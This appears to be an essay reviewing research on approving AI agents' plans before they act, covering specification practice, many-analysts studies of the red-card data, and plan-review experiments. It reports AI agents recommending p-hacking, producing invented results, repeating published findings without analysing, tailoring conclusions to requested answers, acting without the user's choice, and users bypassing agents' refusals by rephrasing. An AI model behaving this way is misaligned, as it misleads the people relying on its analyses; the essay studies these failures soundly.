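Decisions about how to build a program can change what it does in ways that a reviewer could not have approved at the start, because nobody knew about them yet. Suppose a specification for a text editor promises that users can undo any number of changes. To keep the editor fast, the programmer stores past changes in a fixed amount of memory, which has room for only the last thousand. The editor no longer meets the specification, and the customer has to decide whether to accept the limit or a slower editor. The programmer also plans to use an existing search routine, which turns out to let users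 search for patterns as well as exact words. The customer had never thought of this feature but now wants it in the specification.

A stricter review would not solve this problem, because the missing information comes from doing the work. The same problem arose in the wage analysis when Imbens and Xu dropped the men without close counterparts, which changed the group the estimate described.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the research centre Xerox PARC, studied how people use machines. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), she argued that saying an action follows a plan only repeats that it has a purpose, and doesn't explain how people fit what they do to their situation. One of her examples, quoted in the collection *Lessons from Lucy Suchman*, is a canoeist who plans a route before going down a set of rapids. The plan is meant to put the canoeist in a good position to deal with the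 rapids, but it can't get the canoe through them. Suchman calls plans resources for action and argues that they don't determine it.

This makes approval harder when someone else does the work. A canoeist who planned the route can respond when the current pushes the canoe off course, but an analyst who approves a plan and leaves isn't there when the agent finds, for example, that a data file is missing and has to improvise. A useful plan would therefore also specify which discoveries the agent should bring back to the analyst before continuing.

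Software engineers have also produced good software by building a prototype before the implementation instead of writing a specification. Berry and Wing (1984) compared the two methods and suggested that the order might matter less than the fact that, in both, the implementation is the second time through careful thinking about the problem. If they are right, an analyst could get much of the benefit of a plan by having an agent produce a quick trial analysis, studying it, and then choosing the method for the real one. The trial might even work better than a plan, because its results would show the implausible loss in earnings. Berry and Wing's explanation also implies that the person has to do some of the thinking, and an analyst who has an agent both write the plan and carry it out may not have thought the problem through at all.

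### A tidy record of untidy work

Parnas and Clements answered this kind of objection in *A Rational Design Process* (1986). They accept most of the facts behind it: customers don't know exactly what they want, many details emerge only during implementation, and some of those details invalidate the design. They doubt that anyone has ever derived a real system step by step from its requirements, or ever will. They still advise designers to follow the ideal process as closely as possible and to produce the documents it would have produced. When a later discovery invalidates a design document, designers should rewrite it and every design document after it as though the changed design had been the original. Parnas and Clements compare the result to the small programs in textbooks, which authors revise until the programs show what they wish had happened.

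Parnas and Clements call this faking, but they give practical reasons for it. Trying to find the facts before coding produces a better design and less backtracking, even if the search is incomplete. Outsiders can review a project more easily when it follows a standard process. A programmer who joins years later needs to know how the system works now and doesn't need to retrace the designers' false starts. They also want the requirements document to mark what is still unknown, so that programmers don't settle those points by accident.

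This answers the claim that planning is pointless because plans change, but if the designers rewrite the document after the customer has approved it, the customer has not approved the new version. A team that adopts the advice therefore has to show reviewers the important changes as they happen and keep the old versions.

A rewritten record can also mislead people in data analysis, though it usually doesn't in software. Users can judge how well a text editor works without knowing how many designs the programmers abandoned. But suppose an agent tries nine ways of adjusting the wage comparison, picks the one with the largest effect, and rewrites the plan as though it had always intended to use that one. Readers who don't know about the other eight would take the estimate for the result of a single planned analysis and trust it too much. An analyst who wants a tidy plan should also keep a record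 of the methods the agent tried and rejected.

### Specifications for AI agents

Developers working with AI agents have returned to written designs, a practice called spec-driven development. Two of the best-known tools for it are GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes the sequence both tools use, from a specification to a technical plan to a list of tasks. The developer reviews each document before the agent generates the next, and so can approve the goal, the method and the breakdown of the work separately. In the wage example, the analyst could settle what "wages" means before seeing any proposal about comparison groups.

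Parnas and Clements had recommended a similar division of labour. They thought users should ideally write the requirements but are rarely equipped to, so developers should write a draft for the users' representatives to review and approve. In the new tools, the agent writes the draft and the developer approves it.

Developers don't keep the documents as separate as the toolmakers intend. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) found that most users put the "how" into the specification, which the toolmakers reserve for the "what". Of the specifications with implementation detail, 75% named particular classes, functions or library versions. Such names can change when a programmer reorganises the code without changing the program's behaviour, so detailed specifications go out of date sooner. Some users may have had good reason to add the detail, because the agent had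 performed poorly on the task. That reason may become less common as models improve.

The share of specifications with implementation sections also varied widely between tools. A template with a heading for implementation prompts people to fill it in, so a tool's design may partly determine when a team chooses its method. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* recommends making those sections optional and marking them as applying only to the current change, while keeping the description of what the software should do in a lasting document. This is more modest than the aim of Parnas and Clements, who wanted the whole design record kept up to date.

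Plans that agents write seem to be even shorter-lived. Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 36,710 software projects on GitHub in May 2026 and found 85 plan files in ten of them. One project held 66 of the 85, and one contributor had added 64 of those. Developers had never revised 78 of the files after first saving them. The plans mostly listed implementation steps, the files to change and the tests to run. None was mainly about clarifying requirements or exploring alternative designs.

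Abubakar and colleagues searched only the folders that three tools use for plans, and would have missed plans that stayed on a developer's computer or in a general folder for specifications. The small number of files they found therefore does not show that developers rarely plan with agents. The contents of the files are more informative, but they are still weak evidence because most of the files come from one project. A plan that only lists steps and files gives a reviewer one method to accept or reject, and the reviewer has to think of any alternatives without help. The developer may have discussed alternatives with the agent before the plan was written, but the saved file would not show that.

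These studies describe how people write and keep their documents, but they don't test whether the documents lead to better software. The need for good specifications is easier to support. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents design specifications, treats specification design as a separate ability from implementation because it involves foreseeing the consequences of a design and weighing trade-offs. An agent's coding skill is therefore a poor guide to whether a developer can safely approve its specification after a glance. Felder and colleagues learned in interviews that some developers give plans little more than a glance before approving them.

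Handing the coding to an agent may also remove an informal check on the design. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) points out that experienced developers may notice contradictory requirements during implementation and ask about them, whereas an AI system may produce a plausible program from a flawed specification. In Fagan's inspections, the coder usually had to explain the design to the rest of the team before writing any code. A developer can similarly ask an agent to restate the specification and list contradictions and missing cases before it starts. The developer probably has to ask, since research cited by Felder and colleagues shows that language models ask fewer clarifying questions than people do and often leave gaps in a request unresolved.

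## Studies of data analysts choosing methods and writing code

Data analysis is a demanding test for separating method from implementation because a badly designed analysis can still produce a number that looks reasonable. People who use a badly designed program, by contrast, often run into trouble and complain.

### One dataset, 29 answers

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams of researchers the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the referees they had played under during their careers. Two raters had scored the players' skin tone from photographs.

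The teams' results were converted to a common scale, odds ratios, on which 1 would mean that skin tone made no difference. The median estimate was 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency for players with darker skin to get more red cards, and nine found no significant effect.

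That range makes the disagreement look larger than it was. The two highest estimates were very imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for one was 0.11 to 78.66), and 19 of the 29 estimates fell between 1.18 and 1.42. The teams' disagreement over whether there was any effect is harder to dismiss. One team reported a significant effect with an odds ratio of only 1.03, while another estimated 1.28 and could not rule out zero effect.

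Part of the spread came from the teams' use of 21 different sets of covariates, the background characteristics that a model adjusts for. One team leader discovered that adjusting for a player's league and club might explain why some teams had found nothing significant. The dataset listed only each player's current club, but the red cards covered his whole career, so this adjustment could link old red cards to the wrong club. The organisers asked the ten teams that had made the adjustment to rerun their models without it and let them change their final answers.

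Results also seemed to depend on the type of statistical model. Of the six teams that used linear models, three found a significant effect, with a median estimate of 1.21. Of the 15 that used logistic models, which are designed for yes-or-no outcomes, 11 did, with a median of 1.34. These teams differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the model.

Some of the disagreement was probably about what the question meant, which better code would not have settled. "Are dark-skinned players more likely to get red cards?" could refer to the plain difference between two groups, or to the difference that remains between players who behave alike. Three teams adjusted only for the number of games, which suits the first reading. Most adjusted for the player's position, which suits the second, since some positions involve more fouls.

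#### Experts reviewing methods

The project also included something close to plan approval. After the first round, the organisers removed the results from each team's description of its method and sent the descriptions to the other teams for comment. Each team heard from about five others and could then revise its approach. These reviewers had all just worked on the same data, so their comments were better informed than those most analysts using an AI agent will get.

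The final estimates still varied as described above. Teams whose methods had received high confidence ratings reported a median estimate of 1.31, compared with 1.28 for the rest. In a later round, specialists checked each method for seven possible statistical problems, and their ratings were also unrelated to the size of the team's estimate. Teams with more statistical expertise disagreed among themselves about as much as the others.

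These results do not show that the reviewers judged badly, because nobody knows the true effect. They may have been good at spotting weak methods whose estimates happened to fall in the middle. But knowing that experts had approved a method would have helped a reader very little in predicting whether another approved method would give the same answer. In the wage example, an analyst who approves a sound plan could reasonably ask the agent to run a second one.

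### Planning help and execution help

*How Do Data Analysts Respond to AI Assistance?* (Gu, Grunde-McLaughlin et al., 2024) distinguishes two kinds of AI help for analysts. Execution assistance helps carry out a decision the analyst has already made, for example by writing the code for a chosen regression. Planning assistance helps the analyst decide, for example by suggesting a variable to adjust for or a different type of model. The two correspond roughly to implementation and method choice.

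Analysts go back and forth between choosing a method and implementing it. They make a decision, write the code, look at the result and reconsider. Software engineers similarly found that specification and implementation are intertwined.

Analysts' programming knowledge also limits the methods they consider. Gu and colleagues cite Jun and colleagues, among others, for the finding that analysts tend to build on familiar workflows even when other tools would suit the problem better. In Gu and colleagues' own study, one analyst's first plan for the red-card question drew on species distribution modelling, a technique from ecology. An AI that can write code for any method could widen the choice to include methods the analyst doesn't know how to program. But someone would still have to think of the best method, and the analyst would have to understand it well enough to judge it.

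### Suggestions from a hidden experimenter

Gu and colleagues studied how analysts respond to planning help in a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a person secretly plays the machine. Thirteen practising analysts, who all rated their own statistical and programming skills highly, spent about 75 minutes on a reduced version of the red-card data. The researchers told them the result would decide whether the league paid for bias training. A panel beside their code showed suggestions that seemed to come from an AI. An experimenter in another room watched the screen and either chose from 32 prewritten suggestions or got new ones from ChatGPT and corrected them where necessary.

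Each analyst saw about 12 suggestions, roughly ten of them about planning. Twelve of the 13 analysts said some of these contained ideas they had not considered. One had not realised that the skin-tone score combined two people's ratings, and another had not thought of calculating players' ages from their birthdays. The analysts used 47 of the 91 planning suggestions that they could have put into the analysis.

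The analysts also liked suggestions that matched what they already planned to do, partly because the suggestions came with code. One analyst was pleased that the assistant had reached "the same conclusion that I had typed". Such agreement saves work and gives some reassurance, but it doesn't widen the range of methods the analyst considers.

#### Bad timing

Nine analysts said that suggestions they had found unhelpful would have been useful at another time. One ignored a suggestion because they were busy with the variables. Another complained of having to stop and choose between the assistant's direction and their own. Help with planning disrupts analysts more than help with execution because they have to compare two approaches before they know whether the interruption was worthwhile.

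This is a reason to settle the method in a separate phase, before the analyst is absorbed in the code. Five of the analysts wanted broader planning help, and one of them specifically wanted it at the beginning. But several of the useful suggestions concerned details of the data that the analysts had overlooked after they started work, so a single planning phase at the start would have to include some time with the data to reveal these details.

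#### Following without thinking

One analyst said the assistant had turned them into a "clicking machine" and called autopilot "a welcome path that I could choose". The same analyst found one suggestion very convincing but admitted lacking the statistical knowledge to tell whether it was good. Others ignored unfamiliar methods, also without judging them.

Analysts may sometimes have been right to be confused by a suggestion. One suggestion was to adjust for the number of goals a player scored per game, and an analyst reported not understanding why. The doubt was reasonable because a player who is sent off has less time left to score, so the adjustment could distort the effect the analyst was trying to measure.

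The study cannot show how often analysts accept bad methods, because the experimenter tried to offer only good ones. The analysts used 47 of the 91 suggestions, which could reflect careful selection or a fairly arbitrary choice. The version of ChatGPT used is also long out of date, but this matters less than usual because a person chose and corrected the suggestions. Current models can probably produce comparable suggestions without that help.

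### Checking afterwards or stepping in earlier

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) summarises a companion study in which Gu and others watched 22 people check analyses that an AI had finished. The participants sometimes followed the procedure, reading the code and the AI's account of what it had done, and sometimes looked at the data, including the intermediate tables that the code had produced. Many kept switching between a table and the code that had created it.

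A written plan shows the reviewer only the procedure. If the agent attached a few tables from its initial look at the data, such as the surveyed men's earlier earnings in the wage example, the reviewer could check both the procedure and the data before approving anything.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues first observed how 15 people who regularly analysed data worked with ChatGPT and a plug-in that ran its code. Their tasks included cleaning a survey about food, merging five years of national happiness scores, and training a model to predict heart disease. About a third of their 301 prompts tried to steer the AI's actions or methods, and 36 corrected an assumption it had made. One participant wanted each row of the data to belong to several categories, but found after the AI had written the code that it had put each row in only the closest one.

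The researchers then built three versions of an AI assistant, which differed in when the user could step in:

| Version | What the user sees and can edit | When |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational | The finished solution, with follow-up requests | After the AI has done the whole task |
| Stepwise | The assumptions behind one step, then the code for it | At every step |
| Phasewise | Assumptions about the whole task, then a plan, then the code | Three times |

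The phasewise version comes closest to separating the choice of method from its implementation, and it resembles the plan modes that researchers later tested in spreadsheets. For the wage question, it might first list the assumption that "wages" means the yearly earnings column, then propose a plan that names the comparison group, and write the code last. The stepwise version would show the analyst the choice of comparison group when the work reached that step, alongside its code and after the analyst had seen the results of the earlier steps.

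Eighteen people tried all three versions. They felt significantly more in control with the stepwise and phasewise versions, and said these made it easier to intervene, correct the AI and verify its work. But they completed no more tasks successfully than with the conversational version. Task times did not differ between the three versions, despite the extra decisions.

With 18 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement in success. Still, the contrast between how people felt and what they achieved is a reason not to treat a sense of control as evidence that the split works. Users may also feel that verification is easier without finding more errors. For example, a user might read a clear list of assumptions, find nothing odd in it, and become more confident in a wrong answer.

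The comparison does not show how many decisions a person should have to make. Showing everything at once can overwhelm the user, while asking at every step requires attention throughout. Kazemitabaar and colleagues treat this as a trade-off and think each design may suit different situations. Better language models than those used in all three versions are now available. They make fewer mistakes for the user to catch, so any difference in success would probably be even harder to detect.

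### Agents working from a given method

AI agents can now do the entire analysis, but most researchers were not using them that way in early 2026. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a February and March survey of 1,260 social scientists, of whom 81% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents.

Agents do fairly well when someone else has chosen the method. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents write new code for the analyses in 48 published social science papers. The three best agents' estimates had the same sign as the originals more than 85% of the time and fell within the original 95% confidence intervals more than 70% of the time. These are good results for work that used to take a research assistant days, but an agent's work still needs checking if even one estimate in ten has the wrong sign.

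A more detailed test suggests where the remaining differences come from. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to reproduce 72 estimates from a 2014 study of immigration and public support for social policy. With the original code, both agents reproduced the results exactly, apart from one apparent misprint in the paper. With only a description of the methods, they got the sign and the statistical significance right for 69% and 78% of the estimates, but almost never matched the exact figures.

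The agents had to guess at choices the paper did not mention. In one survey, for example, 999,996 in the income column meant that the person had not answered. An analyst who missed this would treat those people as having very high incomes. The paper also left out how education levels were grouped. Different runs of the same agent resolved such points differently, and the number of people in the analysis varied by up to about 1,000. A reviewer could have approved every word of the published method without approving any of these decisions.

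#### Supplying one team's plan

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, provide some of the most direct evidence on what happens when people choose the method and AI does the rest. They gave AI agents the documented method of one human team from the red-card study and let the agents depart from it where they thought this was justified. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's, and the choices the team had not documented did not change the conclusion.

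Advocates of the split would hope for this result, but it comes from one method applied to one dataset. The 2014 immigration study shows that undocumented details can matter more in other analyses. Agreement also doesn't show whether the method was right. If the supplied plan had included a bad adjustment for players' current clubs, the agents could have agreed just as closely on a worse answer.

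### Agents choosing their own methods

In their main experiment, Bertran and colleagues ran agents nearly 5,000 times on three datasets: the red cards, a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American election surveys. They told each agent exactly which quantity to estimate and let it choose everything else. This prevented the agents from disagreeing about the goal, which the human teams may have done.

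The agents' conclusions still differed sharply even though the goal was fixed. On the election surveys, the estimated effect of watching television news ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as how many covariates the agent included and whether it pooled different election years.

About a third of the runs failed an audit for problems such as invented results or estimates of the wrong quantity. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3 did the analyses. Sonnet 4.5 also did the audit, so it may have missed errors that it was prone to make itself. In pilot runs, some agents had skipped the analysis and repeated the published red-card findings from their training. Much better models are now available, and outright failures are probably less common with them.

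Newer agents still vary in their methods. Alizadeh and colleagues ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each, to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Claude Code concluded in two runs that it does, and Codex in three. Of the 72 human teams with a recorded verdict, eight had reached that conclusion. The agents' estimates were also broadly similar to the human teams', despite many differences in method.

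That similarity is reassuring about the answer, but it can hide odd choices. In its main model, Claude Code usually included both the number of immigrants already in a country and the number arriving, which none of the 20 human teams in the comparison had done. It also restricted half of its runs to the 13 countries of the original 2014 study, which only a quarter of the human teams did. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but an analyst who sees a single plan would have no reason to suspect that one part was unusual among experts and another was a habit of the agent.

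*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) compared agents with the original human teams on the red-card question. Each analysis was scored on how strongly it supported an effect, and 86% of the agents' analyses and 76% of the human ones came out as "yes". The human scores were spread fairly evenly, while the agents' scores formed two tight clusters, one at a moderate yes and the other at a weak no. Two runs of an agent could therefore appear to agree firmly or to contradict each other, depending on chance. The agents may also have known the published answer, which would make their agreement with the human teams less impressive.

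#### Noticing a problem and carrying on

Some choices of method are mistakes rather than matters of reasonable disagreement. *Fisher-R1* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 425 statistical tasks, gives an example in which GPT-5.4 analysed data with a few extreme points. The model identified them as outliers but fitted an ordinary linear regression anyway, and reported a highly significant association that those points had produced. A rank-based test, which limits the influence of extreme values, found no significant association.

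The code was valid and the agent had the evidence it needed. Students in the space-capsule experiment similarly opened every relevant reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. A reviewer would probably have approved a plan to "check for outliers, then fit a linear regression." A more useful plan would say what the agent should do if it found outliers.

### When the user wants a particular answer

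A person who controls the method can also use that control badly. Researchers call it p-hacking when someone tries different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. If there is no real effect and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one in $k$ independent tests is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

Ten independent tests at the 5% significance level give a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Tests on the same data are seldom independent, so the exact figure will differ, but the risk still grows with the number of attempts. The time each attempt took used to limit how many analysts could make, whereas an agent can make dozens in an afternoon.

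Bertran and colleagues varied what they told the agents about the hypothesis. Calling it plausible or implausible changed the conclusions only modestly, but encouraging the agents to look for supporting results had a large effect. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most encouraging instructions, depending on the dataset. The audit rejected more than half of the runs that had been told to seek support, compared with just over a fifth of the others. This narrowed the gap but did not close it.

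Alizadeh and colleagues found a similar difference between stating a belief and asking for a result. Telling the agents that they were social scientists who believed immigration reduces support for social policy changed some of their methods, but hardly moved their average estimates. The researchers then tried asking the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Codex's verdicts changed little, with five runs in favour instead of three. Claude Code's changed almost completely:

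| Claude Code, 20 runs each | Neutral request | Request to select supporting results |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates significantly in the expected direction | 18.7% | 26.0% |
| Runs that concluded the hypothesis was supported | 2 | 18 |
| Plans with an explicit rule for reaching a verdict | 11 | 8 |
| Conclusions that quoted such a rule | 10 | 2 |

Most of the estimates still showed no significant effect. The main change was in the agent's conclusions from them, which someone reviewing only the statistical methods would have missed. An analyst should therefore decide before the work starts what would count as support, for example a significant effect on at least four of six outcomes.

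Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the agent leaving out such rules, but going by their figures, this seems to be only part of the explanation. The number of plans without a rule rose only from nine to twelve. At least six of the eight runs with a rule also ended in support, compared with none of the eleven under the neutral request. Putting a rule in the plan evidently did not stop an agent that had been asked for a particular answer, so somebody also has to check that the conclusion applies the rule.

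The finding that a stated belief hardly matters is less certain. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that giving agents different personas was enough to make them draw opposing conclusions from the same data in political science, public health, psychology and biology. On one immigration dataset, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between the estimates of human teams with different ideologies. The two studies' results may differ because the personas were more forceful than the belief that Alizadeh and colleagues added, or because the agents were different. Until someone compares the two approaches directly, it would be prudent to leave one's hopes about the result out of the request.

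#### Requests from real users

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that a company's staff use to analyse trials of product changes. Some users asked whether any seven-day period showed a significant effect, or whether there was a valid reason to remove an inconvenient date. In some sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, including dropping the data from unfavourable days. The company now audits finished sessions for such requests and recommendations.

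Agents sometimes refuse such requests, but according to *Learnings and Pitfalls*, Asher and colleagues showed in 2026 that a user could get past coding agents' refusals by rephrasing the request in a similar way. Asking for a "valid reason" to exclude a day sounds like a question about good method, and the person asking may believe it is one.

These cases are a problem for the simplest version of the split, in which the person chooses the method and the AI carries it out. The person chose with full attention and a clear purpose, but the choice made the result less trustworthy. The person did not defer to the AI, and a useful agent would have objected to the method before implementing it.

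### Keeping track of the alternatives

An agent's plan is a poor guide to how many analyses it will try. In the immigration study, Claude Code's plans implied about 20 statistical models per run, but it ran an average of 53. Many of the extra models were probably sensible checks, but they also gave the agent more results to choose from.

*Inference after coding agents* (2026) notes that agents show some caution about p-hacking, but argues that their self-correction gives no statistical guarantee. It proposes rerunning the agent on random parts of the data. If the agent tends to report a particular analysis only when it looks favourable, the reruns will show this, and the researcher can correct the reported result. This would not work with a human analyst, who would remember the first attempt.

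*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* suggests using agents to sample many plausible analyses and then reporting an m-value, the probability that such an analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme as the one reported. As a rough illustration, three of the 29 red-card teams reported an odds ratio of 1.71 or more, so a researcher who published 1.71 would have an m-value of about 0.1. That low value would suggest that most other reasonable analysts would have found a smaller effect.

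An analyst could use the same idea before choosing a method, by asking for several independent plans and looking at where they differ. For the wage question, if two plans used different comparison groups, the analyst would know to examine that choice, which matters most. Like voting, this fails if all the agents make the same mistake.

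## Experiments on approving an AI's plan before it acts

Approving an agent's plan, or choosing among several, helps only if the person reading can tell a good plan from a bad one. Advocates of plan approval hope that people will judge the AI's approach before they see a finished result and are tempted to accept it. But people can also accept the plan without judging it, in which case they are only deferring to the AI at an earlier stage.

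### Six errands for an AI assistant

In a study by He and colleagues, 248 people used an AI agent, built on GPT-3.5, for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. For each task, the agent wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as a call to a flight-booking program.

The experiment varied involvement in planning and involvement in execution, which gave four groups of 60 to 64 people. About half of the participants could add, delete, split or rewrite steps of the plan, while the others had to use it unchanged. Within each half, some participants approved or corrected every action as the agent worked, and the rest let it run. The table gives the range of average scores across the groups for plan quality (out of 5) and for calibrated trust, which rewards trusting only the perfect plans:

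| Job | Fault in the AI's plan | Calibrated trust in the plan | Plan quality, unedited | Plan quality when people could edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Both trades in one main step, so the agent makes only one | 0.11–0.27 | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Credit card payment | No step to look up the full card number | 0.11–0.21 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Television repair | A last step that matches no available action | 0.03–0.10 | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 |
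| Alarms | None | 0.80–0.97 | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 |
| Flights | None | 0.82–0.90 | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 |
| Trip to Japan | None | 0.75–0.85 | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 |

Average calibrated trust was 0.51 in the group with no involvement and 0.50 in each of the other groups, about what a person would get by trusting every original plan. The researchers had expected editing to improve calibrated trust, but the only significant effect was on the alarm job, where editing made it worse.

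The people who could not edit all judged the same plans, so these scores convert directly into rates of trust. On average, they trusted sound and flawed plans equally often, 87% of the time. Shaw and Nave's participants, by contrast, accepted the AI's correct answers more often than its wrong ones.

The scoring is a little unfair to the participants. The credit card plan counted as flawed, but the agent got the right result from it 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so trusting it was not foolish. Trust in the currency plan was more clearly misplaced. That plan never worked unedited, yet 80% to 89% of the people who could not edit it trusted it. It failed because this particular tool turns each main step into one action. The tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan would have looked sensible to a participant who had forgotten it.

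#### What editing and oversight changed

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and they deleted steps about twice as often as they added them. Editing improved the currency plan a little but lowered the average quality across all six jobs from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7, mainly because people spoiled plans that had been perfect. Editing can only make a perfect plan worse, in real use as well as in the laboratory. Half of the plans were sound to begin with, so review helps overall only if people repair a larger share of the flawed plans than they spoil of the sound ones.

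Plan quality is only a means to an end, so the share of correct results matters more:

| Correct results | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
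| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing the plan fixed a few currency trades but broke more of the alarms. People who could oversee the actions but not edit the plan never completed both trades, because they could not add a step once the agent had started. After approving a plan, people may therefore be unable to fix a mistake even when they notice it.

Overseeing the execution helped significantly only with the trip to Japan. The plan for that job was perfect and included a step for the user to choose between itineraries. When the agent ran by itself, it made that choice without asking and usually picked an itinerary that broke the user's requirements. Nobody could have caught this by reviewing the plan. At least 57% of the people in the group with no involvement also trusted the wrong result, so reading a plan first had not made them check the result carefully. Oversight raised the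 success rate to only 23%, since many people who could have corrected the itinerary didn't notice that it broke the requirements.

People who edited plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and were less confident in the plans afterwards. Some doubt would have been useful if they had directed it at the flawed plans. One participant found planning "really challenging" and wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

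GPT-3.5 is now very old, and it made mistakes in carrying out about a third of the perfect plans. Current agents would make far fewer of these mistakes, which would probably shrink the benefit of watching each action. People may not judge plans any better, though, because newer models also write more convincing ones. The participants were paid online workers who earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. They lost no real money when a currency trade failed, so they may have read less carefully than people would if their own bank accounts were involved.

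The experiment also had no group that saw only the finished result, so it cannot show whether people defer less when they see a plan. It does show that people can defer to a plan, just as they do to an answer.

### Choosing the better of two plans

Perhaps people cannot tell whether a single plan will work but can recognise the better of two. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* with 126 people and 300 questions in mathematics and trivia. For each question, language models wrote two plans that did not reveal the answer. Participants picked the plan they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly. The software then gave them one of the two at random, regardless of their choice, and they had three minutes to follow it and answer the question, using a calculator or a web search.

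The random assignment let the researchers compare what people preferred with what worked. A simple average could have made a plan look good because skilled people happened to get it, so they used a model from educational testing that separates the two. In simplified form, it gives a person of skill $\theta$ the following chance of answering correctly:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(\theta-\beta)}}$$

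Here $\beta$ is the difficulty of the question with a given plan, and $\gamma$ is how sharply the result depends on skill. Both plans are for the same question, so the one with the lower $\beta$ is more helpful. The model also accounts for how long people took to reach their correct answers.

People preferred the more helpful plan for 52% of the mathematics questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions; guessing would give 50% for both. For 129 of the 300 questions, most people preferred the less helpful plan.

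Some of this poor result is probably noise. Each plan had only about seven attempts on average, so the researchers must sometimes have labelled the wrong plan as more helpful, which pushes any measure of agreement towards 50%. But they also checked whether individuals did better when they happened to get the plan they had picked. That comparison doesn't depend on the labels, and it rarely showed any difference in accuracy or speed.

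People carried out these plans themselves, whereas someone using plan mode approves a plan for an agent to carry out. Balepur and colleagues also tested that case by having an agent built on GPT-4o follow the same plans. The plan people preferred helped the agent more on 55.3% of the mathematics questions and 49% of the trivia questions. Having another AI choose the plan didn't help much either. When GPT-4o judged which plan would help people more, it was right 58.7% of the time for mathematics and 56.3% for trivia.

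#### Why the flaws stayed hidden

The researchers read through all 129 cases in which most people had preferred the less helpful plan. One trivia question involved the country of origin of the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a New Zealand cricket team. The preferred plan used a single search to find this. When one participant tried it, the search engine returned an irrelevant page about a tournament. The other plan used two smaller searches, and everybody who followed it got the right answer. A reader could hardly have known in advance that the single search would fail, and one search looks like less work than two.

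Familiarity also misled people. In one problem, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, making four free throws and five two-point shots in each game, and people had to find her average number of three-point shots per game. Most people preferred a plan that works with season totals and divides at the end, but only 30% of those who followed it answered correctly. The other plan first finds that she scores 23 points per game, then subtracts 4 and 10, leaving 9 points, or three shots. Everyone who followed it answered correctly.

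Both basketball plans are mathematically valid, which was typical. In a sample of 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans, most failures came from carrying out a correct step badly. People therefore had to predict how a plan would go in practice, which is harder than checking it for errors. They tended to prefer shorter plans and, in trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. These features partly explained which plans people preferred, but explained little about which plans helped them.

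The experiment was a hard test of plan approval because researchers had checked the plans by hand, so people were usually choosing between two reasonable options. Someone who can't rank two valid ways of solving a basketball problem might still reject a flawed plan, such as comparing disadvantaged trainees with men in a national survey. The results are more worrying when people must approve a plausible method whose weaknesses appear only in use, which strengthens the case for a trial run.

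### Making people stop and think

If people accept plans because they read them passively, a tool could make them think before continuing. Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and requiring doctors to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to decisions people make with AI advice. Participants had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, wait for it, or choose whether to see it at all. These measures reduced overreliance more than explanations did. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the measures that worked best, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. This is a problem for designing a review step, because reviewers who dislike thinking hard probably need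 the most help.

The advice in that experiment was a recommendation for a single decision, whereas Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on AI plans. Their study had 214 online participants and five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. GPT-4o had written a plan and a matching draft for each task in advance. The researchers put one fault into each of three plans: a wrong step, a missing step and irrelevant steps. Each fault carried over into the draft.

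Participants read the plan and draft, rated how ready they were for use, and then did one of the following, depending on their group:

- People in the "assumptions" group (45) picked at least one step and said what the AI must have assumed in choosing it. They could pick from a list or write their own answer.
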